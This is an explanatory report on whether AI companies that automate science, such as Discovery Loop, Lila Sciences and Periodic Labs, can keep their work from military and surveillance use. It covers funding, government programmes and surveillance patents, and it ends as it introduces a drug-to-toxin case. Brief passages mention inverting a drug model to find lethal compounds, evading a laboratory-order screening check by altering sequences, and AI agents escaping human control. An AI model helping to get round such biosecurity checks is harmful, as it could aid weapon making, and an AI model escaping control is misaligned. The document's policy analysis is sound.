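# How AI companies that automate science can limit military and surveillance uses of their work

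## Dual use and the idea of a restricted scope

Some companies build artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out scientific research and do not sell chatbots or general-purpose assistants. They hope to produce medicines, materials and cheap clean energy. These aims seem far from weapons, targeting (selecting and locating people or objects to attack) and human tracking (using data to identify people and follow their movements, contacts or behaviour). How much military and surveillance use a company avoids by building AI only for science depends on where it sets limits between the laboratory and the final user, and on who else can obtain its work.

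### Terms

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian ends and harmful or military ones. The European Union's 2021 export regulation, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including anything that helps in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Definition of dual-use items*, on the Luxembourg government's public-services portal Guichet.lu, gives the example of a natural strain of the Ebola virus that medical researchers study but someone else could turn into a weapon. The summary of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, adds intelligence and law enforcement to the non-civilian uses. This wider definition suits AI because border police can use a face-matching program as readily as an army can.

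Exposure is the extent to which a company's models, tools, results or staff end up serving military or surveillance work. A weather-forecasting firm that has never dealt with the military still has some exposure if an air force uses its forecasts to plan missions.

A scope restriction is a developer's decision to build or sell only for certain purposes. The maker of a protein-design program, for example, might license it only to hospitals and drug companies. A company can also describe its scope without prohibiting anything. Discovery Loop, a start-up that former Google researchers founded in August 2026, says on its website that it plans to automate experiments in machine learning, science and engineering. The site doesn't list any customers or uses that the company would refuse.

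An automated-science system proposes experiments, runs them, evaluates the results and repeats. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes an early one called Adam, which investigated yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King excludes purely predictive programs such as AlphaFold, which computes the shapes of proteins, because people give them the problem, the data and the measure of success.

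A general-purpose model is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks. An example is the model behind a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and describes photographs. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur in *General-purpose AI models*, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A model built only to simulate the weather would probably not qualify under European Commission guidelines summarised by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

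In many of the newer automated-science systems that King surveys, a general-purpose large language model plans the work, writes the code and operates the other tools. These systems may be able to do whatever their language models can do, whereas Adam could do little beyond yeast genetics.

### From research aim to final use

King's second robot scientist, Eve, worked on early drug discovery. It screened compounds, learned from the results and picked the next ones to test. Suppose a company builds a larger version of Eve to look for antiviral drugs, with a language model to plan the research and robots to carry it out.

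When a company first chooses a research aim, it can exclude weapons, targeting and human tracking in its charter or research agenda. A limit is easiest to set at this point, because there is nothing yet to misuse. However, it governs only the company's own projects, and their subject matter may have both beneficial and harmful uses from the start. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the knowledge behind gene therapy can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

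Developers choose the training data and the model they start from. For a drug-discovery system, they can leave out faces and aerial photographs, which it doesn't need. They can hardly leave out toxicity, since a drug must not poison the patient, and a model that ranks molecules by how harmful they are can identify the most harmful as well as the safest. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues inverted a model optimised for therapeutics and obtained lethal compounds. If developers start from a general-purpose model, the system also inherits that model's unrelated abilities unless someone manages to remove them.

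Next the company decides whether to hand over the model itself, let customers query it over the internet, or deliver only finished results. If customers query a hosted model, the company can screen their requests. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an independent program check every order to a remotely operated laboratory before synthesis, predict what the requested sequence would do in the body, and halt the order for human review if the danger passes a threshold. They add that an attacker can evade this check by altering a sequence until the program passes it, or by making the material on a desktop DNA printer instead.

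Restrictions on customers rely on identity checks and contracts. EU export law already requires an exporter applying for a dual-use authorisation to state the end-user, the country of destination and the end-use, and to keep records for five years, according to EUR-Lex. For sensitive research systems, Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted academic or government institutions, with identity verification and audits. Their scheme is aimed at malicious users, and as described it could well admit a state's own weapons laboratory, since that is a government institution.

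Someone other than the AI company carries out the final use of its work. A company that hosts its system can still read the logs and close a customer's account. But closing the account won't prevent the customer from using a molecule's structure, a laboratory protocol or a copy of the model that they already have.

### Four routes to military and police users

A company's work can reach an army or a police force through direct sale, reuse of published results, transfer of the model or code, or an investor, partner or acquirer.

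Direct sale is the most visible route to military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that in spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks of the US Department of War (the Pentagon, called the Department of Defense until September 2025). Some companies with civilian products have also taken on military work, without having to leave their fields of science. The Bulletin mentions Debut, a cosmetics biotechnology firm that took a $2 million agreement in 2024 to help the Pentagon develop a biomanufacturing facility, and Sion Power, a maker of electric car batteries that has turned to products for military drones.

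Anyone can use published results without a contract, and the researchers may never learn of it. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) examined more than 40,000 research papers and patents from three decades of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Computer vision research has contributed to more than 11,000 surveillance patents, and the number of papers that led to such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Most of the papers and patents examined in detail describe technology for extracting data about humans. Many patents never become products, so the count measures interest in surveillance uses rather than surveillance itself. Computer vision is also unusually easy to use for surveillance because so many of its images show people, and a similar count for polymer chemistry would presumably be far lower. Still, when an institution's computer vision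 papers lead to patents at all, most of those papers lead to surveillance patents, so this use of published work is ordinary in the field.

Anyone who obtains the model or code, whether through an open release, a licence or theft, can use it to produce new results in directions the developer never chose. Tomašev and colleagues think automated laboratories may attract state and corporate espionage. They regard control over computing power as a more reliable way to limit who can run such systems, because algorithms and data are easy to copy.

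The remaining route is through other organisations with a stake in the company. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet, Google's parent, among the investors who put $1.2 billion into Discovery Loop, and Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet will also supply the start-up's cloud computing. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use". None of this gives the Pentagon access to Discovery Loop's systems. Owning shares does not by itself give Alphabet the right to use the technology, so whether it can depends on the terms of the investment and the cloud contract. Some investors do have aims beyond a financial return. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence community, put about $2 million into the data-analysis firm Palantir in an early round, and by 2008 Palantir was doing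 business with the national security agencies, the Bulletin recounts, though Palantir had wanted such customers from the beginning.

A partnership can bring a tool into a military institution while the tool remains, on paper, for science. The Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up research with AI, involves the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy. A Google DeepMind statement published by Brookhaven National Laboratory lists national security among the challenges the programme addresses. Google Cloud (2026) describes an early access programme that offers Google DeepMind's science tools to all 17 laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons or their components. An acquirer has more control than a partner because a new owner can usually rewrite the policy as well as use the product.

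### Three claims a company might make

A company that wants credit for staying out of military work might say "we do not sell to the military", "our product cannot do this" or "our work will not contribute to this". These claims require very different amounts of control, though people conflate them in conversation.

"We do not sell to the military" is a claim about the company's own sales, so an auditor with the customer list could check most of it. But the word "military" may or may not cover an intelligence agency, a police force, a university group on a defence grant, or a cloud reseller whose client is an army. Management can also change its mind, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. Still, a company that wants to keep this promise can do so, at least until a government tries to compel it to sell.

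A company that says "our product cannot do this" is making a claim about what the product can do in anyone's hands. A single counterexample disproves it, such as a test in which the system picks out people in drone footage. Testers cannot run enough tests to rule out that result after a customer has retrained the system, connected it to other software or reversed its objective. Calling the product scientific does not limit what it can do, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The claim would have been quite safe for Adam, but it is much less safe for a system meant to improve anything measurable. Discovery Loop expects its approach to work on any learning loop in science and engineering with measurable outcomes, and the error rate of a program that recognises people on video is also measurable.

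The promise "Our work will not contribute to this" covers anything done by anyone who ever learns from the work. To keep it, a company would have to follow its results through other people's papers, patents and products for decades and be able to stop them, and it can do neither. Secrecy would help, but a company that kept all its findings secret would give up much of the public benefit for which it does science. The promise is even harder to keep for a company that automates machine learning research, because a better training method improves military models along with all the others. Such a company can instead honestly describe the steps it takes to make contribution less likely.

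A limit on what a product can do does not imply a limit on who can buy it. If a company sells a weather model to an air force, it may truthfully say that the model cannot select a target, but not that it has no military customers.

### The case for declining, and two objections

Much of the case for declining military work is that a company loses control of its technology after selling it. During the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, Firstpost reported a fear among technology workers that once a company concedes to military demands, its technology will be used in ways its makers never intended. Critics cited by the Bulletin argue that AI models are already opaque and that classified operations hide them further, so a supplier may be unable to tell whether a customer respects the agreed limits. A company can avoid this problem by not supplying classified networks.

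Other reasons concern the uses themselves. Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of Google DeepMind and now head of Discovery Loop, wrote in February 2026 that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and that surveillance systems are prone to political and discriminatory misuse. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots objects that the technologies it opposes "reduce living people to data points". Companies can also lose researchers over such work. Multiple Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes her decision to existing military contracts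 rather than speculative fears about AI. A few such departures would affect a small research company more than they affect Google.

One argument against these limits is that others will do the work anyway, and there is good evidence for it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video and images. Google let its contract lapse, but Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic carried on, and Maven is now a permanent programme. In 2026 Anthropic held to its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted it, and Google was among the companies that stepped in. The natural answer to the problem of replacement is for companies to refuse together. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI had signed a letter asking their leaders to do this, but both companies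 signed with the Pentagon anyway.

The argument concerns only the total amount of military AI in the world. A company concerned with what its own systems and staff contribute to can reduce its exposure to nearly nothing by declining military work, whatever its competitors do. Maven's survival is also a coarse measure of the effect of Google's exit, which may have delayed the programme or lowered its quality.

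The other main objection is that democracies need capable defences. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of the weapons maker Anduril, says that responsible investment in defence technology helps to "deter unnecessary wars". Palantir's Shyam Sankar argues that competition with China has put the United States in an undeclared emergency. Both men's companies sell to the Pentagon, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them. Frank Kendall, a former senior Pentagon official, argues more modestly that armed forces will adopt whatever gives them an advantage, so the task is to manage the technology and keep it within the laws of armed conflict. People who refuse all contact with the military have little say in how that is done.

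Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, replies that a company can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand of the current US administration. Before he resigned, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says was never evaluated. He accepts much of the defence argument but rejects unconditional contracts. The defence argument is especially strong for a science company because some military research directly protects people. For example, a company that refuses every defence customer can't help one develop a vaccine against an engineered virus.

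The two objections also weaken each other, because if competitors make one company's refusal futile by supplying the same thing, the refusal does almost no harm to national defence. Which objection applies depends on how easily the customer can find a substitute. Several firms sell broadly similar language models, and the Pentagon replaced one supplier with others within months. If a company's automated laboratory could do something no rival's could, its refusal would matter, and the government would have more reason to put pressure on it.

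## What automated-science companies build and who pays for it

Discovery Loop has started with experiments that run entirely on computers, while Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are building robotic laboratories. FutureHouse, a non-profit, and its spin-out Edison Scientific make AI agents that read papers and analyse data. Sakana AI in Tokyo wrote a program that automates machine learning research, and it also sells AI to Japanese banks. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to build an AI that explains the world without acting in it. None of them appears to have promised to keep its whole organisation out of military or surveillance work. Lila's shareholders include In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence community's investment arm.

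### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals announced the company Discovery Loop on 5 August 2026. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, and Vinyals had helped lead Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Dean wrote in a launch thread that the four had worked together for between 14 and 30 years (reprinted by Jacobs in *Radical Reads*, for the investment firm Radical Ventures). Wilson Sonsini (2026), the company's law firm, describes Discovery Loop as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside profit.

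Discovery Loop is named after the experimental cycle that defines an automated-science system. The company wants AI agents to run thousands of these cycles at once, starting with machine learning research. An experiment might change one step of a training algorithm, train a small model with it and measure whether the model makes fewer errors. These experiments run entirely on computers, so nobody has to wait for a cell culture to grow. The company will be its own first customer, and Dean expects the rapid feedback to improve the product. Its methods could also improve military models, so the company may have to deal with military use of its work before it reaches any other science.

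The company plans to move into chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials next, according to *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Le has conceded that today's models are not very good at coming up with new ideas worth testing. People and models will therefore propose experiments together at first, and the company hopes to automate more of the process later.

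By December 2026 Discovery Loop had 43 staff. They had built their own version control system, file system and scheduler for computing jobs, and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. Dean says that productivity per person is at least ten times what his staff have seen elsewhere, but he does not name the metrics or the organisations he is using for comparison.

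Discovery Loop has not announced a product. Jeff Dean says it has begun to share early results with a small group of unnamed companies. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo, calls the company's commercial plans undefined. Discovery Loop has therefore not had to show publicly whether it would turn away a military customer.

Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet also invested, as did more than 200 individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. The company has not disclosed its valuation. In August it was negotiating to raise roughly $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed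 to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the final terms were similar, the new investors together own about a tenth of the company, and Alphabet owns less than that. Jeff Dean gives no figure for Alphabet's share.

Alphabet's computing power may matter more to Discovery Loop than Alphabet's money. Dean told an audience at Stanford that only giants such as Google used to have the infrastructure for large-scale machine learning research, but that a small team with enough funding can now rent it. A company that rents its computers depends on its supplier for every experiment. Discovery Loop could presumably switch cloud providers if it fell out with Google, though the other large American providers also have military customers.

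Hinton's investment is only weak evidence that the company is cautious about military work. He criticised Google in 2025 for reversing its position on military AI, but he could have invested for any number of reasons, and an individual with a small holding seldom has a say in whom a company sells to.

### What the founders have said about weapons and surveillance

In 2018, during the protests against Project Maven, Dean told VentureBeat that he had signed an open letter against using machine learning for autonomous weapons. He also said that a company faces a continuum of decisions, and that offering Gmail to military services seemed fine to him. That year he also signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, writes in Transformer that Dean later posted against using AI for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

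The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens national security, and Anthropic sued. In March 2026 Dean went further than most executives at Anthropic's competitors by joining a brief in its support. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, filed the brief.

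His statements about fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans do not cover software that picks targets for an officer to approve, or the tracking of people in other countries, though he may object to these uses as well. Someone who would give an army email might also give it a program for designing vaccines or batteries. Dean was speaking for himself while he worked at Google, and his opinions do not bind the company he later founded with three other people. No comparable statements by Ghemawat, Le or Vinyals have turned up.

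Discovery Loop has no known commitment on weapons, targeting or human tracking. Dean does not raise the subject in his launch thread or his December post. If the company has set a binding limit, it is most likely in the certificate of incorporation, where Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to name the benefit it pursues. The purpose Dean gives publicly is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster, which would not exclude any customer.

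Discovery Loop lists "securing cyberspace" among the challenges that its systems should eventually take on. In the launch thread, Dean said he expected the approach to help with parts of nearly all 14 Grand Challenges, goals that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2008. They include preventing nuclear terror, cheap solar energy and clean water. A company could work on either security problem for purely protective reasons, but defence and intelligence agencies would be among its most obvious customers.

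### Why Dean left Google

Dean left about three months after Google signed its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, but has not publicly connected the two events.

Dean was asked at Stanford what he could do outside Google that he could not do inside it. He said that everyone in a small company can focus on one goal, without the other business and distractions of a large organisation. He did not criticise Google, and he admitted that leaving made him a little nervous. He gave a similar account to Steven Levy, who interviewed the founders for *Wired* in August. In the passage that Turner quotes, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tried over several meetings to keep the four, but they decided they wanted "the fun–and the freedom–of doing a startup".

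Turner had more reason than most people to see Dean's departure as a protest. He had campaigned inside Google against the Pentagon agreement, had lunch with Dean, and wanted him to threaten to resign if Google signed. He does not think Dean made that threat. After Dean left, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, but that no public information indicated that the Pentagon deal was the cause. Axios likewise reported the resignations over the deal separately from Dean's departure.

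The arrangements with Google also look more like an amicable split than a protest, since Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power. Dean may also have had private reasons, but those would not be company policy.

### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Periodic Labs wants to automate physical science, starting with materials. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who came from OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the materials and chemistry team at Google Brain and DeepMind. At Google, Cubuk worked on GNoME, an AI tool that predicted more than two million new crystals. Each predicted crystal is only a candidate until someone makes it and measures its properties.

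Periodic therefore plans self-driving laboratories in which AI agents design experiments, robots carry them out and the agents analyse the results. Particle.news' *Periodic Labs Launches With $300 Million Seed to Build AI Scientists* describes new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, as an early target. The laboratories will also record failed trials. Scientific journals publish few failures, so a model trained only on papers learns mostly from successes. Periodic would also own data that its competitors could not download.

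Bort (2025), in *Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers raise whopping $300M seed to automate science*, lists Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Eric Schmidt and Jeff Bezos among Periodic's backers, and Dean also invested. Periodic says it is helping a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips have trouble shedding heat, and that it trains custom agents for the manufacturer's engineers. Periodic reportedly has customers in the defence industry too. No contract or named customer has emerged to confirm these reports, but they are plausible because aerospace and weapons makers have the same problems with heat and weight as civilian manufacturers.

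Lila Sciences covers more fields. The venture firm Flagship Pioneering, which also created the vaccine maker Moderna, founded Lila in 2023 to pursue what it calls "scientific superintelligence". Lila's main product is its "AI Science Factory", a laboratory where models propose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials and automated equipment performs them. Lila raised $200 million before its public launch in March 2025 and several hundred million more that autumn, partly from Nvidia's venture arm. It wants to open its laboratories to companies in fields such as drug development and energy.

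Like Periodic, Lila sells the capacity to run experiments, which customers can use on their own problems. When a drug company buys one molecule, the seller knows what it has sold, but if the drug company buys time in an automated laboratory, the seller has to look at each project to know what the work is for.

### FutureHouse, Sakana AI and LawZero

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in San Francisco in 2023, with money from Eric Schmidt, to automate research in biology. In May 2025 FutureHouse opened a web platform with agents that search the literature, check whether anyone has already done an experiment and help plan chemistry work. Its Robin system proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin generated the hypotheses and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work.

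FutureHouse spun out Edison Scientific in November 2025 to sell this kind of system, and Edison raised about $70 million from venture investors soon afterwards. Its first product, Kosmos, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In the paper that introduced it, Kosmos read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code in an average run, and independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. The intended customers are academic and industrial researchers. Kosmos analyses whatever dataset a user uploads, so whether it is used only for science depends partly on who has an account and what data they upload.

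Sakana AI also works outside science. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in Tokyo in 2023, and it became widely known for the AI Scientist, a program that generates a machine-learning idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. The company published the code, so the AI Scientist serves more as an advertisement for its methods than as a product. Its paying customers include the bank MUFG and the securities firm Daiwa, and the Japanese government has granted it computing time.

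The available accounts of Sakana's defence connections are second-hand. Journalists reported in late 2025 that In-Q-Tel had joined a funding round and that Sakana was seeking defence work in Japan. Neither report shows that a military body uses the AI Scientist. Sakana licenses later versions of that program under a variant of the Responsible AI License, a template that lets developers forbid particular uses of their code, but this licence does not restrict what the company builds for other customers. Dean has also invested in Sakana. Fortune (2025) counted it among 37 AI start-ups that he had backed in two years, so his small investments are weak evidence that he approves of everything those companies do.

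LawZero has the most explicit safety purpose of the six. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain data, and it would answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses or to judge whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous.

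Scientist AI would meet the definition of an automated-science system only if somebody connected it to a laboratory and let it repeat experiments. LawZero's main concern is that AI agents might escape human control, so the model is designed to have no goals. This design does not by itself rule out surveillance, because an intelligence analyst could still use the model to estimate the probability that two phone records belong to the same person.

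### How government money widens a scope

Military money can change what a company works on even if the company keeps doing science. Suppose a start-up designs heat-resistant alloys for power stations, and a defence agency offers to pay for one that suits a missile. The start-up would need to change only the properties that its system searches for. It would use the same models and furnaces, and could still call itself a materials company on its website.

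In-Q-Tel, an independent non-profit that the CIA helped set up in 1999, often combines an investment with paid work to adapt a product for intelligence agencies. Its investment in Lila does not show that an agency uses Lila's laboratories, and the agencies might want only better sensors or a faster way to identify a new pathogen. But Lila now has a shareholder whose purpose is to find intelligence uses for its technology, and a policy of refusing intelligence agencies as customers would put the company at odds with that shareholder.

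Lila also takes part in the Genesis Mission, and in December 2025 Periodic was among 24 organisations that signed agreements to collaborate on it. President Trump had created the programme by executive order a month earlier, directing the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform.

A company in the Genesis Mission could work only on fusion or the electricity grid, or it could help one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Its exposure to military use depends on which laboratory it works with, what the project is and whether the laboratory may reuse the tools elsewhere. An outsider who knows only that a company takes part can therefore conclude very little about military use of its work.

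The Department of War has funded automated science since before any of these six organisations existed. In 2016 researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory described ARES, a robot that planned and ran its own experiments on growing carbon nanotubes. DARPA, the department's research agency, later started a programme called Accelerated Molecular Discovery to find molecules for uses including medicines, coatings and fuels. Peniston (2026) reports in *Shaped charges from coffee grounds?* that the Pentagon's science chief, Joseph Jewell, regards AI, biotechnology and new production methods as key to military capability. A reliable total for the department's spending on AI for science is hard to find, so it is difficult to estimate how much of the field's income the department could provide.

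*The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that an influx of military money has been drawing technology companies away from consumers and back towards government contracts. Automated-science companies may find such contracts more attractive than most companies do, because a robotic laboratory is expensive to run and a new drug or alloy can take years to earn anything.

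With $1.2 billion in private money and 43 employees, Discovery Loop can afford to refuse a contract for a while. But its investors will eventually expect a return, and without a written restriction its managers would have to justify refusing each profitable offer.

### Reasons for choosing science

A company that chose science to avoid military work would refuse a military customer with a scientific problem, while one that chose science because it looked profitable or interesting would probably welcome the customer. Their websites may not show this difference before such a customer arrives.

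By this standard, there is little sign that any of the six chose its field to avoid the military. Discovery Loop's founders talk about focus and freedom, and they started with machine learning because it gives quick feedback. Periodic has a commercial reason to emphasize laboratory data, since published data are incomplete and available to everyone. Lila's investors include an intelligence fund, and Sakana works in finance as well as science. FutureHouse began as a charitable effort to speed up biology. LawZero did choose its design to prevent harm, but chiefly harm from an AI that acts against human wishes, which is a different problem from a military using an AI that follows its orders.

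A company that has said nothing publicly about military uses of its work may still care about them. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, a founder who privately intends to refuse weapons work has good reason not to announce it. A start-up may also put off writing a policy until it has something to sell. But customers, employees and later managers cannot hold a company to an intention it never published, and a new owner may not know about it.

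In the table, "none found" means that no public statement or programme turned up. An organisation could still have an unadvertised restriction in its terms of service or charter.

| Organisation | Stated aim | First product | Customers | Main funders | Government programmes | Published military or surveillance restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Automate machine learning research, then science and engineering | None announced; internal system for machine learning experiments | Itself; shares early results with a few unnamed companies | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet and others ($1.2 billion) | None found | None found |
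| Lila Sciences | "Scientific superintelligence" | Automated laboratories | Companies in fields such as drug development and energy | Flagship Pioneering, Nvidia, In-Q-Tel | Genesis Mission | None found |
| Periodic Labs | Automate physical science, starting with materials | Self-driving laboratories and custom agents for engineers | A semiconductor manufacturer; unconfirmed reports of defence customers | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and others ($300 million) | Genesis Mission | None found |
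| FutureHouse and Edison Scientific | Automate research, starting with biology | FutureHouse's research agents; Edison's Kosmos | Academic and industrial researchers | Eric Schmidt (FutureHouse); venture investors (Edison, about $70 million) | None found | None found |
| Sakana AI | Develop new AI methods and apply them in Japan | The AI Scientist, with published code | MUFG, Daiwa | MUFG, Khosla Ventures, Nvidia; In-Q-Tel, according to press reports | Japanese computing grant; unconfirmed reports of defence work | None found for the company; the AI Scientist's licence limits some uses |
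| LawZero | Build safe AI that has no goals of its own | Scientist AI, in development | None announced | Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute (about $30 million) | None found | None found |

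## Which military and surveillance uses a science focus excludes

A science focus keeps a company furthest from targeting and the tracking of people, because both depend on information about particular people and places that most laboratories have no reason to collect. It protects much less where designing the weapon is a scientific problem, as with poisons, pathogens and missile parts. Machine learning research is the hardest to confine, since a better training method helps with nearly everything, including targeting.

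### What targeting and human tracking require

Armed forces group much of this work under the term ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) explains that ISTAR systems help a force use its sensors and manage the information they gather, so that it can link its operations on the battlefield. One of its examples is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can both watch an area and attack.

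Targeting starts with observations, such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns or intercepted phone signals. These usually have to be recent, because a truck photographed last week may have moved. Software or an analyst then identifies the objects or people in the data and locates them. Identifying a particular person takes information such as a face, a phone number or a list of contacts. The result, with coordinates, has to reach an officer or a weapon in time. A force that follows the law also needs some check on whether the target is legitimate and who else is nearby.

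Tracking people requires no weapon and can work with older data. An investigator may only want to know where a phone spent the past month. But a record of the phone's movements is of little use until someone connects it to a name, so tracking depends even more heavily on data about identity. Many companies already hold such data. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the personal data companies collect to target advertisements and rank search results is also valuable intelligence.

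Israel's military used three AI systems in Gaza, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. All of them relied on personally identifiable information, and Khlaaf and colleagues connect the systems' errors with a heavy civilian death toll. None was a general-purpose model, so an army that has the data can evidently do this kind of work without one.

### What laboratories and research agents have instead

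King describes AI scientists as systems that draw on published papers, models and simulations, and run experiments in real laboratories. The sensors in a robotic laboratory are instruments such as microscopes and spectrometers, pointed at a sample a few centimetres away. Its records identify compounds and batches. It moves liquids and heats things inside one building. A research agent that works only on a computer has papers, code and whatever datasets its user supplies.

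A company that only designs medicines has no reason to build a live video feed, a database of faces or a link to a command post. These would be expensive and wouldn't help it design drugs, so nobody has to enforce the part of a scope restriction that rules them out.

King also notes that opponents in warfare try to deceive each other, whereas nature does not try to deceive scientists. Armies hide tanks under nets and put out inflatable decoys. A system trained only on experiments has not been trained to recognize such tricks, so a military customer would have to adapt it further.

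However, an army already owns cameras, intelligence files and command links, and usually goes to an outside company for software to interpret them. Since a science company mostly leaves out what the army already has, the exclusion holds only if the company's software is also useless for interpreting the army's data. A program that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein easily meets that condition. An agent that analyses any dataset its user uploads, like Edison's Kosmos, might not, because software that looks for patterns in a table of gene activity may also find them in a table of phone locations.

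Some sciences also collect data on people's identity and location. Epidemiologists use phone data to study how people's movements spread disease, and geneticists hold DNA that can identify a person and their relatives. In 2018 police in California found the Golden State Killer by comparing DNA from a crime scene with profiles on a genealogy website. A company that says it does science therefore gives a weaker assurance against surveillance uses than one that says it works on molecules.

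### Computer vision and surveillance patents

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published the final version of *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, their study of computer vision, in Nature in 2025. They collected papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the field's main meetings, from 1990 to 2020, and the patents that cite those papers. The collection included more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025).

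The researchers used citations to trace ideas from papers to patents and count how many papers contributed to surveillance. The fivefold rise between the 1990s and the 2010s comes from this count. The researchers also annotated a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand to find out what kind of data the technology extracts. In that subset, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data relating to humans. Some dealt with faces and other body parts, some with people shopping or attending events, and some with the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time.

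These percentages do not measure how much of computer vision exists for surveillance. A driverless car that detects pedestrians also extracts data about humans, and a patent can cite a paper without using much of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose a narrower category for its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It looked for algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. It noted that many of these have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs, and cautioned that only a small segment of computer vision may relate to any particular area of interest.

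Still, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT have the most surveillance-linked work, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, and none of them is a specialist surveillance firm. Their papers may give little sign of surveillance uses, because researchers in the field often call people "objects". 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* reports that this jargon was one reason for reading the 100 documents by hand.

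Companies that automate science use computer vision too, since a robot has to find the right test tube. A program that counts stained cells will not help anyone track pedestrians, but if a company publishes a better general method for detecting objects, others can train it to detect pedestrians.

### Medicines, poisons and pathogens

In chemistry and biology, a company can come close to a weapon without any data about people. The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had asked it to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI, a question its staff had never considered. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, published their answer in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

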